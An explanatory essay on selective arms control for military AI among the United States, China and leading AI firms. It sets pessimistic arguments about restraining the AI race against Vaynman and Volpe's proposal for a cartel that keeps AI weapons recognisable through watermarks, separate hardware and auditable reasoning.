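# Selective arms control and collusion among leading states and firms in AI

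## The race, the rivals and the idea of limited cooperation

Selective arms control in artificial intelligence (AI) means that rival states limit particular military capabilities or practices while still competing in everything else. The rivals here are the United States and China, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They compete for better models, stronger armed forces and customers, and the two governments have little trust in each other. The question is whether these rivals can still gain from keeping military uses of AI visibly separate from civilian ones.

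Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two scholars of international security, think rivals in the AI race can cooperate in limited ways. Their paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, a volume commissioned by the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that could do most valuable tasks at least as well as people, with some autonomy.) Vaynman and Volpe describe the arrangement they want as collusion, meaning cooperation between rivals for their joint advantage, often at the expense of outsiders. Collusion in this sense need not be illegal. Some other contributors to the volume would rather let the race continue, while others worry about far more than weapons.

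### The rivals

The United States and China stand well ahead of other states in AI. In *The Great AI Game*, an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, Späth (2026) argues that no other state, whatever it spends, can realistically secure independent access to every link in the chain behind advanced AI, from chips, energy and data centres to talent and finished models. The United States also appears to be well ahead of China in compute, the computing power (chiefly specialised chips in data centres) that developers use to train and run AI models. An article in *Foreign Affairs* estimates that American firms control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around ten per cent.

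Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, but private firms lead the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) warn in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that such firms may give too little weight to national interests. A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026), a research centre at Stanford, puts the number of leading firms at around five, but says it could be as low as two or as high as a dozen.

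In late 2026 the main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Other firms hold strong positions without building the best-known models. Nvidia designs the leading chips, Amazon and Microsoft run large data centres, and Palantir supplies software for using AI in military planning.

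All these firms may soon lose their lead. Open-source models, which anyone can download and run, have repeatedly come close to frontier performance within months. Späth considers this the main reason weaker states can still obtain good AI. He thinks open-source models could stop catching up, however, because the leading firms are trying to prevent others from copying their models cheaply.

### Three races under one name

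People use "the AI race" to refer to several contests. Kahl and Mitre count at least five between the United States and China alone in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. Three contests matter most for arms control.

The best known is the race for frontier models, in which developers try to build the most capable system first. Many people in Washington see it as a sprint towards AGI, and the US government's AI Action Plan compares it with the space race. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, objects that the space race had a clear end, a flag on the Moon, and that AI has none. Späth is closer to the government's view, at least for the two leaders. He thinks being first at the frontier helps decide which of them dominates. The disagreement matters because a state that believes in a finish line expects to lose much more by slowing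 down.

Armed forces are in a different race, to put AI to use, and the evidence here comes from actual wars. Späth, drawing largely on press reports, describes how American planners used the Maven Smart System, a Pentagon targeting system, to select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours in February 2026. Maven ran on Palantir's data software and Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model. Späth adds that Ukrainian drones can lock onto a target and strike it after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. Having the best model does not guarantee success in this race. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in a July 2025 article that lasting military and economic advantage would go to countries that spread AI through their institutions, whether or not they invented it. The article covered both "classrooms" and "battlefields".

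The race is also for markets. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a strategy paper from the consultancy American Global Strategies, urges the United States to win a "race for global adoption", so that foreign governments and firms buy American chips, cloud services and models rather than Chinese ones. In this race, price and quantity matter as much as performance. American companies also compete with one another for these customers, so the rivalry is not only between countries.

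Selective arms control would apply to the military race and leave the other two open. But Maven used a model that its maker also sells to ordinary businesses, so progress at the commercial frontier had directly contributed to the choice of targets. Any attempt to restrain one race has to deal with advances that carry over from another.

### Arms control is not disarmament

Arms control is an agreement or understanding between rivals to limit the development, production, deployment or use of some weapon or capability. The modern idea took shape around 1960, and its best-known statement is *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) credits them with the most widely used definition. They started from the view that even potential enemies always share some military interests.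 Both sides have an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, reducing the cost and risk of the arms competition, and limiting the scope and violence of war if it comes.

Schelling made the same point using game theory. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. War and preparation for war are not zero-sum, because both sides can end up worse off than they needed to be. His article *The Future of Arms Control* (1961) therefore treats arms control as an extension of strategy in which a state works with its potential enemies as well as against them.

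Jervis points out in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that even the most hardened cold warriors accepted that Washington and Moscow could negotiate about some things. Schelling and Halperin made the bolder claim that the two had major reasons to cooperate in military policy itself, where most people thought the conflict was sharpest. It followed that arms control and a sound defence policy could serve the same ends, because a country was safer if its enemy felt safe enough not to strike first.

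Disarmament aims to reduce or abolish weapons, and its supporters generally hold that weapons are themselves a major cause of war. By contrast, Larsen and Wirtz (2009), in *Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, treat arms control as a means to security that may leave the number of weapons unchanged or even raise it. Schelling (1960) had such a case in mind when he discussed measures against surprise attack in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*. If a state's nuclear forces can survive a first strike, its leaders do not need to fire in haste. Each side therefore gains when both sides' forces become harder to destroy, and neither has to scrap any weapons.

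Arms control does not require a treaty. Larsen and Wirtz include informal and unilateral steps, such as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 and 1992, through which Washington and Moscow made cuts without a formal agreement. For AI, the useful term is partial restraint, which means that a state holds back on some military uses, by agreement or alone, and keeps the rest.

The theory has weak points that apply to AI as much as to missiles. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, recalls that Schelling gave very different advice in 1961, the year the book appeared. During the Berlin crisis he sent President Kennedy a paper on how to use nuclear weapons as a bargaining tool. He argued that any nuclear strike should be meant to show resolve and raise the level of risk, and that destroying the target was incidental. Gavin finds little in this plan that was stabilising. A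 government that wants to avoid war may still want to keep its rival frightened, and it will then resist limits that would prevent it from doing so.

Jervis adds that if one side is highly aggressive, the two sides still share some interests, but good arms control and good military policy will often diverge. The logic of arms control therefore cannot settle how much Washington and Beijing have in common on military AI, which depends on the two governments themselves. Donald Brennan, another founder of the field, is quoted by Arms Control Wonk as proposing a test that suits this case well, which is that the controls should remove more danger than they add.

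### Why rivals arm, and what a limit needs

States arm against each other even when neither plans to attack. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard explanation. The security dilemma arises because many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could seize Germany's colonies and stop its trade. The powerful fleet Germany built before the First World War also had a defensive purpose, but Britain saw it as a weapon that could only be aimed at Britain.

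Deterrence can make this worse. To deter is to dissuade an attacker by making an attack look likely to fail or to do the attacker more harm than good. Lamberth and Scharre write in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that, at the start of the Second World War, Hitler held back for a time from bombing British cities because he feared that Britain would reply in kind. But the military forces that make such threats believable also alarm nervous neighbours. According to Jervis, theorists of deterrence fear wars that start because threats were too weak, while theorists of the security dilemma fear wars that start because threats were too strong. The war that began in 1939 is an example of the first and, more disputably, the war that began in 1914 is an example of the second.

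A first-mover advantage, which is what a state or firm gains by reaching a capability before its rivals, adds urgency to the race. When American officials and scientists argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive coming second. Supporters replied, in words that Jervis quotes, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." Neither camp could prove its case in advance. This advantage differs from the benefit of striking first in a war, which was Schelling and Halperin's main worry. Because it rewards fast development rather than fast action in a crisis, a measure that reduces one advantage may do nothing about the other.

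Limits also face the problem of dual use, where a technology has both civilian and military applications. The internal combustion engine, for example, drives both tractors and tanks. Lamberth and Scharre note that the arms treaties of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries restricted particular weapons or ways of using them, but not such underlying technologies. They expect AI to be more like the engine than a specific weapon such as the submarine. They therefore consider a ban on all military AI unworkable, but think states might manage to prohibit some applications. The feasibility of such limits depends largely on how easily outsiders can tell military systems from civilian ones, and on how much else inspectors would see while checking.

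Verification means judging from monitoring and inspection whether a party is keeping an agreement. Fujimoto and Benz describe an ingenious example from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. The method worked because both sides accepted the physics. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement that would show what an AI system will do.

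### Three answers

Writers take three positions on restraining the AI race. Some hold that rivals cannot restrain it or should not try, and Sarah Kreps adds that a faster, more open race might be safer because it would shorten the uncertain period before AGI. Vaynman and Volpe would let competition continue but have leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to set and enforce common standards that keep military AI recognisable. Advocates of wider limits, including Miles Brundage, see the danger in the rushed development of AI itself and want safeguards well beyond weapons.

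## The case that the race cannot or should not be restrained

Opponents of restraint make two claims: that rivals cannot restrain the AI race, because they would never keep an agreement that mattered, and that the leading country should not try, because it would give up an advantage it needs. These claims need different evidence, because whether a government thinks limits would work does not determine whether it wants them.

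In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) calls proposals for an AI safety treaty with China, a ban on lethal AI drones and a pause in development "both unwise and unlikely to succeed". He has a financial interest in the race, as a technology investor with stakes in Nvidia, Microsoft and many AI start-ups.

### Why restraint might be impossible

The most systematic argument that the AI race cannot be restrained is in *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), which starts from John Maynard Keynes's prediction in 1930 that people would soon work 15 hours a week. Productivity has since risen about eightfold, but people still work roughly twice as long as Keynes expected. Dasdan thinks competition traps firms, because each gains by producing more whatever its rivals do, even though all of them would be better off if they cut hours together. He believes AI developers and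 their governments are in the same trap. He wrote the paper with help from AI models and calls it preliminary.

Dasdan argues that such a trap requires five conditions. Several actors decide independently. Each can either hold back or press ahead, and pressing ahead harms the others. Each actor does better by pressing ahead, whatever the others do. Yet they would all prefer everyone holding back to everyone pressing ahead. Finally, nobody can enforce an agreement to hold back. Dasdan proves that under these conditions the only stable outcome is for everyone to press ahead. The proof is sound but adds little, because the result follows almost immediately from the assumption that each actor always does better by pressing ahead. The important question is whether that assumption is true of AI.

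Dasdan also tries to measure how hard the problem is. He rates each of the five conditions at 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, multiplies the ratings and takes the fifth root. AI scores 3,981, while nuclear rivalry, climate change and bank runs score 1,000 each. He describes the gap as "orders-of-magnitude", but 3,981 is only about four times 1,000. The higher score applies only to AGI or something beyond it. He puts today's competition at about 1,000, the same as climate change, though his formula gives nearly 1,600. The ratings are his own judgements, so the index reflects his ranking of these problems and cannot confirm it.

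Dasdan's comparison with earlier arms control is more useful. He holds that favourable circumstances helped states achieve substantial, if imperfect, cooperation on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. He finds that conditions are less favourable for AI on all eight dimensions he considers.

| Dimension | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, military only | High, military only | Extreme, military and economic |
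| Separating civilian from military use | Partly possible | Possible through levels of uranium enrichment | Impossible |
| Verification | Visible facilities | Detectable materials | Software that outsiders cannot observe |
| Effect on reputation | Strong taboo | Stigma, mixed with prestige | Prestige |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | Low |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Conventional weapons | None |
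| Time available to act | Decades | Decades | Years |
| Motives for development | Military | Military | Military and economic together |

Dasdan considers it decisive that civilian and military AI cannot be separated. Nuclear power stations run on low-enriched uranium, whereas a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so inspectors can measure the difference. In AI, companies and armies use the same models, training methods and chips. Dasdan calls military and civilian AI "identical technologies with different deployment contexts". A state that wanted to stop military AI would therefore have to stop civilian AI too, which he thinks would ruin its economy. Even if generals agreed to stop, companies would carry on for profit, and their advances would still reach the armed forces.

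Dasdan's claim of inseparability is the only part of his argument that would rule out selective arms control. Most of the paper is about slowing AI as a whole, and a government could accept all of that and still agree to keep AI out of, say, nuclear launch decisions. Dasdan asserts inseparability for AI in general, without examining military uses one by one.

Several of the other comparisons are weaker than the table suggests. It counts AI's military and economic value against it at least twice, under strategic value and under motives. Dasdan calls the barriers to entry low, yet he puts the cost of frontier development at hundreds of millions of dollars, and Späth's study of the supply chain found that only the United States and China could realistically secure every part of it. The table lists biological weapons as verifiable, but Dasdan elsewhere cites research showing that verification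 failures left the Biological Weapons Convention largely ineffective. If states held back from these weapons anyway, the weapons' limited military value may explain that better than inspection does.

Dasdan's main evidence from events is the war in Ukraine. Both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, and forecasters expected Ukraine to make 4.5 million in 2025. He reasons that if governments could not restrain remotely piloted drones, which outsiders can see and count, they will do worse with autonomous ones. But Russia and Ukraine were already at war, and he names no drone agreement that either broke. The case shows how fast states arm once they are fighting, but it is poor evidence about whether rivals at peace could keep a limit.

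Ferguson reaches the same conclusion on more practical grounds. Drone designs, explosives, chips and open-source models are already widespread and fairly easy to hide, so he doubts that even the major powers acting together could fully control them. He also argues that human operators could not react in time to 10,000 AI-guided drones attacking at once, and that only AI-guided defences could stop them. A state that gave up such systems would lose its defence against such an attack as well as the ability to launch one.

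Ferguson also finds it hard to imagine Washington or Beijing letting the other inspect its AI models. The major powers spend heavily on breaking into each other's AI systems, and an inspector with access to a rival's best models would be well placed to spy on them or help design cyberweapons against them. Although he is pessimistic about broad agreements, he thinks the two governments might cooperate more narrowly to stop AI models from starting a war by accident or helping terrorists.

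### Why restraint might be unwise

Dasdan's argument cannot support the claim that restraint is unwise, because it assumes that everyone would gain if all sides held back. Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg reject that assumption for the United States in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (July 2026). Dodge is a research scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence policy institute, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They start from the view that a country must have its own cutting-edge AI to be a great power, for economic as much as military reasons.

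Dodge and Hochberg take their view of arms races from the strategist Colin Gray, whose essay *The Arms Race Is About Politics* appeared in the early 1970s. Gray held that states compete in weapons because they want incompatible things, and that limiting the weapons does not resolve the conflict. Dodge and Hochberg think the United States and China want different world orders, and they cite Chinese planning for an invasion of Taiwan. Schelling and Halperin had expected enemies to have the most to gain from arms control. Gray later argued, in *House of Cards*, that adversaries with different strategic cultures cannot agree on limits that matter, which would mean that the states that most need arms control are the least able to get it.

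Their main practical argument is that limits would not bind both sides equally. They argue that courts and officials enforce treaties in the United States, while in China the Communist Party stands above the law and would make sure that nobody obeyed. They also think China has another reason to favour an agreement: it is behind in chips and in the most capable models, and could close the gap by speeding up while everyone else slows down. A side that keeps its word also stops learning about the technology it has renounced, while a side that cheats keeps learning.

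Dodge and Hochberg support this with historical examples. Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles, and the Soviet Union had a poor record of keeping arms agreements. They also cite Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. Some of the knowledge and trained staff it spread ended up in weapons programmes. They conclude that a joint AI body could likewise spread the capability it was meant to control.

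They want the United States to act alone instead, denying China, Russia, Iran and North Korea access to advanced chips, cloud computing, software and skilled people while developing its own AI at full speed. They write that "going as quickly as possible is the only plausible way" to stay ahead, and cite estimates that Western control of key inputs could last another five to ten years.

This case is weakest in its account of what China would do. Dodge and Hochberg state as fact that Beijing "intends to cheat", but their evidence is China's conduct under trade agreements and the behaviour of two other states in the last century. Their German example also supports a narrower lesson than the one they draw. By their own account, the other powers knew about the violations but lacked the will to respond, so firmer enforcement might have helped where better monitoring would not.

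Dodge and Hochberg's remedy is also hard to reconcile with their doubts about verification. They argue that inspectors cannot monitor or cap computing power, yet a policy of denial requires officials to know where advanced chips go. They describe how hard this already is. Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking such chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg could answer that export controls, unlike a treaty, do not need China's consent. But if the United States can track chips well enough to withhold them, it can also check some kinds of limit. According to a note to the article, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section containing these arguments, and Dodge and Hochberg then edited it.

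### Leaders and followers

President Trump's argument rests on the American lead. When a reporter in Ireland asked him on 13 September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

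Trump went further on 26 September, after a summit with Xi Jinping in Washington that produced a channel for dealing with AI incidents. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the US lead at one to two years and said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later he added that working with Xi to govern AI would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

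The remark about opening up is an argument against sharing technology, but it still allows for some limits on use. Washington and Moscow limited their missiles while keeping their warhead designs secret. The remark counts against arms control only where checking a limit would mean showing a rival how the best systems work.

The argument also holds only while the lead lasts. Ferguson thinks that China's AI industry has nearly caught up with America's and that the United States is far behind in drones. Chinese manufacturers expected to make 8 to 15 million drones in 2026, while a Pentagon plan aimed for 300,000 by 2027. A country can therefore lead in AI models while trailing in the machines that carry them. A leader that expects its rival to catch up has a reason to negotiate while it still has something to bargain with.

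Evidence that China's leaders reason in the same way is indirect. In May 2026 Trump said Xi had told him in private that "the two countries are fighting for it", as Guldogan (2026) reports in *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China’s Xi*. In public, Xi took the opposite line on 19 November 2026, when he called on both countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

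Dodge and Hochberg would not be reassured, because they regard China's 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization as an attempt to write the rules and slow the leader down. They may be right, but their reading is hard to test, since they take China's offer to negotiate as a sign of hostile aims and a refusal would count as one too. Combined with Trump's rule, this reading makes agreement nearly impossible by definition, because the leader has no reason to accept limits and nobody should trust a follower who asks for them.

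### The argument step by step

These writers do not all argue in the same way, but their reasoning fits together into a single case:

1. Advanced AI largely decides how much economic and military power a state has.
2. The United States and China will each seek that power whatever the other does.
3. Nobody can limit military AI without also limiting civilian AI.
4. Neither side could reliably check whether the other was keeping a limit.
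5. The two countries will therefore not keep any limit that matters.
6. If they signed one anyway, the United States would obey it and China would not.
7. The United States is ahead, and its lead is worth more to it than the safety a limit could bring.
8. The United States should therefore refuse limits and move as fast as it can.

Steps 1 to 5 support the claim that restraint is impossible, and the remaining steps support the further claim that it is unwise. Dasdan relies most on inseparability and the failure of verification. His argument does not require China and the United States to be enemies, because in his model even well-meaning rivals race. He would reject step 7, at least for AGI, because he thinks a catastrophe would affect the winner too. Ferguson relies mainly on the difficulty of verification and hardly at all on an American lead.

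Dodge and Hochberg use nearly every step of the argument, but they rely most on the claim that only the United States would obey a limit. Without that claim, their objection to a mutual limit rests on the value of staying ahead, which is Trump's starting point. His remarks do not depend on Chinese cheating or on any problem with inspection. Better verification could therefore change Dasdan's mind about what is possible without changing Trump's policy.

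Sarah Kreps's case for a faster race would replace step 7 with a different reason for speed that could apply even to a country that is behind.

### Two meanings of "inevitable"

People who call the race inevitable may mean that it is certain to continue or that it is not worth resisting. Dasdan means something close to the first. He writes that such tragedies come about "through inevitability", and he predicts that voluntary pauses will fail or quickly collapse. But this is a forecast, since he later says coordination is "only structurally difficult" and names events that would prove him wrong, such as a verified pause of at least twelve months that includes the major developers, or a global cap on compute that holds without cheating. He also suggests that the most workable approach would include a consortium of the leading AI powers, although he expects it to leave most of the problem in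 place.

Dodge and Hochberg put the chance that a treaty would limit cutting-edge work in autocracies at "essentially zero". They think an agreement that both sides keep is impossible. Their title calls AI arms control a disastrous mistake because they fear Washington would sign an agreement that only it would keep.

Trump's statements are about what his government will choose to do. On 19 November 2026 he told an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" AI, and said "we won't allow that to happen", according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He evidently believes regulation is possible, since he promises to block it. His administration has also accepted, at least in words, a limit on one military use of AI while it races in everything else. On 20 November Treasury Secretary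 Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military operation, and that this had nothing to do with competition, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

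## The case for selective collusion

Vaynman and Volpe agree with the pessimists that rivals cannot control AI itself. But they think governments and companies can partly decide how much military and civilian AI overlap, whereas Dasdan treats that overlap as a fixed property of the technology. In "Competition and Collusion", their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, they propose that the leading states and companies keep AI weapons easy to recognise.

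The proposal would not ban military or civilian AI. Members of the coalition could build as many AI weapons as they liked, provided observers could tell what they were. Most arms control agreements cap or forbid something. Vaynman has worked on that kind too, as a senior adviser in the State Department's arms control bureau from 2022 to 2024, according to the Nuclear Security Working Group's *Dr. Jane Vaynman*.

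### Why they give up on controlling AI itself

Vaynman and Volpe use "distinguishability" to mean how easily an observer can tell military systems from civilian ones. A battleship's guns and armour show that it is military, but the same algorithms can organise a supply chain or a swarm of attack drones. To tell these uses apart, inspectors would probably need the algorithms, the training data and details of how each side uses its models.

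They would then learn much more than whether the other side was keeping the agreement. AI is highly integrated, meaning that armed forces and businesses use it for many purposes, so an inspection could expose military weaknesses and trade secrets unrelated to the limit. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration the dead zone. They surveyed 24 military technologies and found that arms control had failed for almost every technology in that zone.

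This is also why they reject an "IAEA for AI". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants, and states accept its inspectors because the plants reveal little about a country's tanks, aircraft or ships. A large data centre could reveal far more. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that one computing cluster may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector there could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

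Even so, some kinds of limit have a chance of working. Daley thinks states might monitor very large training runs, because these need data centres and power supplies that are visible. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies Vaynman and Volpe's framework to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It accepts that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but argues that a project to build superintelligence would look different from most civilian AI work. The economy would also not yet depend on such a system, so inspections would expose less. However, this exception holds only if the projects do look different, and a company could pursue superintelligence on the same clusters it uses for commercial products.

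### A line that policy can move

Vaynman and Volpe see AI as an enabling technology that changes many other weapons, as Lamberth and Scharre do, and think it is a mistake to regard it as a superweapon. On this view, the important questions are how AI changes ships, missiles and drones, and whether outsiders can still recognise the military versions.

Among earlier enabling technologies, the combustion engine and stealth technology made military machines look less like civilian ones, while digital computing and advanced manufacturing made the two harder to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to make them harder to tell apart too if nobody intervenes, partly because it speeds up the conversion of civilian technology into weapons. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, fighters quickly turned commercial drones into weapons. Vaynman and Volpe argue that with AI, such conversions could take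 hours where they once took months.

AI can also remove the physical features that used to identify a weapon. A crewless warship needs no cabins or life-support systems, so a navy could add missile launchers to an AI-guided freighter and send it among ordinary cargo ships. Cruise missiles have long been easy to tell from anything civilian, but some now use AI to choose targets and avoid defences, and the advances in autonomy behind this also go into small commercial drones.

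The forecast that civilian technology could be converted to military use within hours is plausible for software but less so for whole weapons. A developer might retrain a navigation model in an afternoon, but a shipyard would need longer to install launchers, and someone would still have to supply the missiles. AI therefore makes some military capabilities easier to disguise as civilian technology, but it does not make every civilian machine quick to convert into a weapon.

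Vaynman and Volpe's 2023 article uses the history of long-range rockets to show that policy can also have the opposite effect. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space programme and its nuclear missiles. Washington wanted to inspect both space and missile sites as part of a proposed freeze on missiles, and Moscow refused. Both countries then began to put their missiles in hardened underground silos, where they were more likely to survive an attack, while their space agencies kept launching large liquid-fuelled rockets from pads above ground. By 1971 American intelligence could easily tell the two apart. Washington stopped demanding inspections, which made it easier to reach the missile agreements of the 1970s.

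The rocket case supports the claim that decisions about design and deployment can create a visible line, which can make agreement easier. But neither government drew the line for that purpose. Silos protected missiles, so the armed forces had little reason to disguise a missile as a space rocket and leave it on an open pad. A digital marker in a weapon's software would give them no comparable benefit, so they would have more reason to leave it out. The rocket case is therefore better evidence for measures that armed forces want anyway, such as keeping military AI on isolated networks, than for measures that only help observers.

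The 2025 proposal also marks a change in Vaynman and Volpe's advice. In 2023 they expected attempts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges" and suggested that states regulate behaviour instead. Trump and Xi's reported understanding that humans must be involved in any major military operation is a rule of that kind. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledged that states can respond to violations of such rules only after the damage is done. Making weapons recognisable is meant to help earlier, while states are still building them.

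### What the leaders would gain

Vaynman and Volpe argue that recognisable weapons benefit the countries and companies that are ahead in AI. Military strength gives a state leverage in peacetime only if its rivals know about it, and a leader has the most strength to reveal. A weaker state may prefer to leave its rivals uncertain.

States would also find it harder to pass off military programmes as civilian ones, and would have less need to, because the cartel would allow them to build the weapons openly. Finally, keeping weapons recognisable would leave room for later agreements. If some AI weapon became too dangerous or expensive, rivals could limit it while continuing to compete in others, which they could no longer do once military AI had been absorbed into civilian systems.

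The last two gains are in tension. States lose little by being open about their weapons while no rule limits them, but a limit would give them a reason to hide weapons again. Vaynman and Volpe answer that early standards would be hard to undo, because states and companies would have built their systems around them. They point out that Iran found it harder to conceal nuclear work because it had already accepted inspections. By the same reasoning, the cartel should set its standards before anyone proposes to limit a particular weapon.

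The claim that leaders share this interest is an inference, and the chapter gives no example of a government choosing recognisable weapons to promote stability. Secrecy has military value because an enemy that understands how a weapon works can prepare against it. The proposal would require states to reveal less than full openness would, because a state could mark a missile as military without revealing how its targeting works. But such a mark would add little to the state's leverage, which depends on rivals believing that the missile is effective.

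### Who should make the rules

In the simplest arrangement, one dominant power, in practice the United States, would set and enforce the rules. Vaynman and Volpe think this would fail because AI is too widespread and lacks the choke points found in technologies that depend on rare materials or specialised factories. They cite American restrictions on advanced chips, which did not stop Chinese firms such as DeepSeek from building competitive models.

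That evidence supports a narrower claim than the one they make. Advanced AI does have choke points because, as Daley notes, the semiconductor supply chain is concentrated and often brittle. DeepSeek's success shows only that controlling chips did not give Washington control over its rival. Their conclusion still holds, but for a different reason: slowing China down would be much easier than making it accept American rules for its own weapons.

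A deal between Washington and Beijing would be more realistic, and the superpowers' cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons offers a model. Vaynman and Volpe still consider it insufficient, because they count the European Union and others as significant AI powers and think private companies may matter as much as states in deciding how AI is used. The second objection is stronger than the first. The United States and China are far ahead of everyone else, but companies design the models and chips to which the standards would apply. Even if governments imposed the standards by law, they would depend on the companies' engineers to make them work.

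Vaynman and Volpe therefore favour a cartel of leading states and companies. It would restrict how its members build military AI, rather than restricting what they sell to raise prices, as an ordinary cartel does. Members would follow one set of rules, and everyone else would face stricter conditions. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that some forms of AI governance can protect the leading firms and make it harder for newcomers to compete.

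They do not name the cartel's members, and their reasoning makes the members hard to choose. They hold that cartels work best when the members are few and have similar interests and capabilities, but they reject a two-power deal because it would include too few of the important players. Each additional state or company would extend the cartel's reach but probably make its members less alike. Even the smallest useful cartel would include two governments that are preparing for a possible war with each other.

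### What the cartel would require

Vaynman and Volpe leave the detailed rules to "a future, more extensive study" but offer a few preliminary examples. Developers would embed in every military AI system a digital watermark, a cryptographic signature that inspectors could read. Military AI might also run on dedicated chips or specially configured hardware, and its developers would work on networks with no physical connection to civilian ones.

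Other rules would govern how military systems reach decisions. Many civilian models are black boxes whose reasoning people cannot follow, but military systems would have to record their reasoning in a form people could follow, with checkpoints where auditors could examine, for example, why a system chose a target. The cartel would audit these systems regularly, monitor the sites where developers build them, and check that the required features were present and working.

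The rules would also extend to non-members. A country that wanted advanced military AI or a security guarantee from a member would have to adopt the same standards, much as countries that import nuclear technology have to accept safeguards. This would suit the United States, which has many treaty allies, better than China, which has few. Threatening to withhold military AI works only on countries that cannot get it elsewhere, so this incentive is in tension with the claim that AI has no choke points. Security guarantees are harder to replace, so they may be the stronger incentive.

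Under these rules, a navy in the cartel could build a fleet of AI-guided missile ships if it fitted them with the required hardware and watermarks. Inspectors who boarded one could then confirm that it was a warship. But a navy that wanted to pass the ship off as a crewless freighter would leave the watermark out. Watermarks therefore would not help inspectors find the weapons that pose the danger, which belong to states that break the rules. A missing watermark would be reassuring only if the cartel had some other way to find unmarked weapons.

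Separate hardware would help here because a military that relied on special chips and isolated networks could not quickly convert civilian systems. But it would also reduce the benefit of using commercial AI. Under the cartel's rules, the Pentagon might still use Claude in its Maven targeting system, but only in a marked version on separate equipment, and the Pentagon would have to be able to explain the model's recommendations. Vaynman and Volpe do not estimate what this would cost or how much it would delay the adoption of new models.

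Kreps and colleagues, the volume's editors, praise the proposal for moving the problem "from the technically intractable to the politically challenging", though it does so only in part. Political agreement could give military AI a recognisable form, but finding AI weapons without that form would remain a technical problem.

### The world the proposal assumes

Vaynman and Volpe's most important stated assumption is that the major powers will reach each AI milestone at nearly the same time, so none will lead alone long enough to reshape the international order. Even a state with a temporary lead would hesitate to gamble on it, because it would be unsure how large the lead was or how long it would last.

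Trump's remarks in September 2026 suggest that he thinks the gap is larger. In *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, an opinion piece in Pakistan's *Express Tribune*, Mahmood (2026) argues that Washington now wants a two-year lead before it talks to Beijing, and that past arms control succeeded only between equals. Vaynman and Volpe conceded in 2023 that rough equality might be essential, and noted that China seemed unwilling to consider arms control until it caught up. A large gap could therefore deter both sides from negotiating.

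A two-year lead would weaken their assumption but not refute it, because they mainly deny that a lead would be decisive. But governments act on what they believe, and Daley points out that a leading state that expects a lasting and decisive advantage has no incentive to join a monitoring scheme, even if the trailing state would welcome one. The same reasoning applies to the cartel, whose founders concede that it would fail if cheating, or reaching AGI first, brought a large enough advantage.

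Vaynman and Volpe also assume that other governments and companies will notice major breakthroughs. They do not expect governments to classify everything, because private firms lead the field and have commercial reasons to publicise their advances. They cite Anthropic's announcement in November 2024 that it had deployed Claude in a top-secret environment to help an American nuclear security agency evaluate risks. This openness was limited, since outsiders learned that the government was testing the model but could not see the work. Vaynman and Volpe warn that a visible commercial sector could provide cover for secret military programmes.

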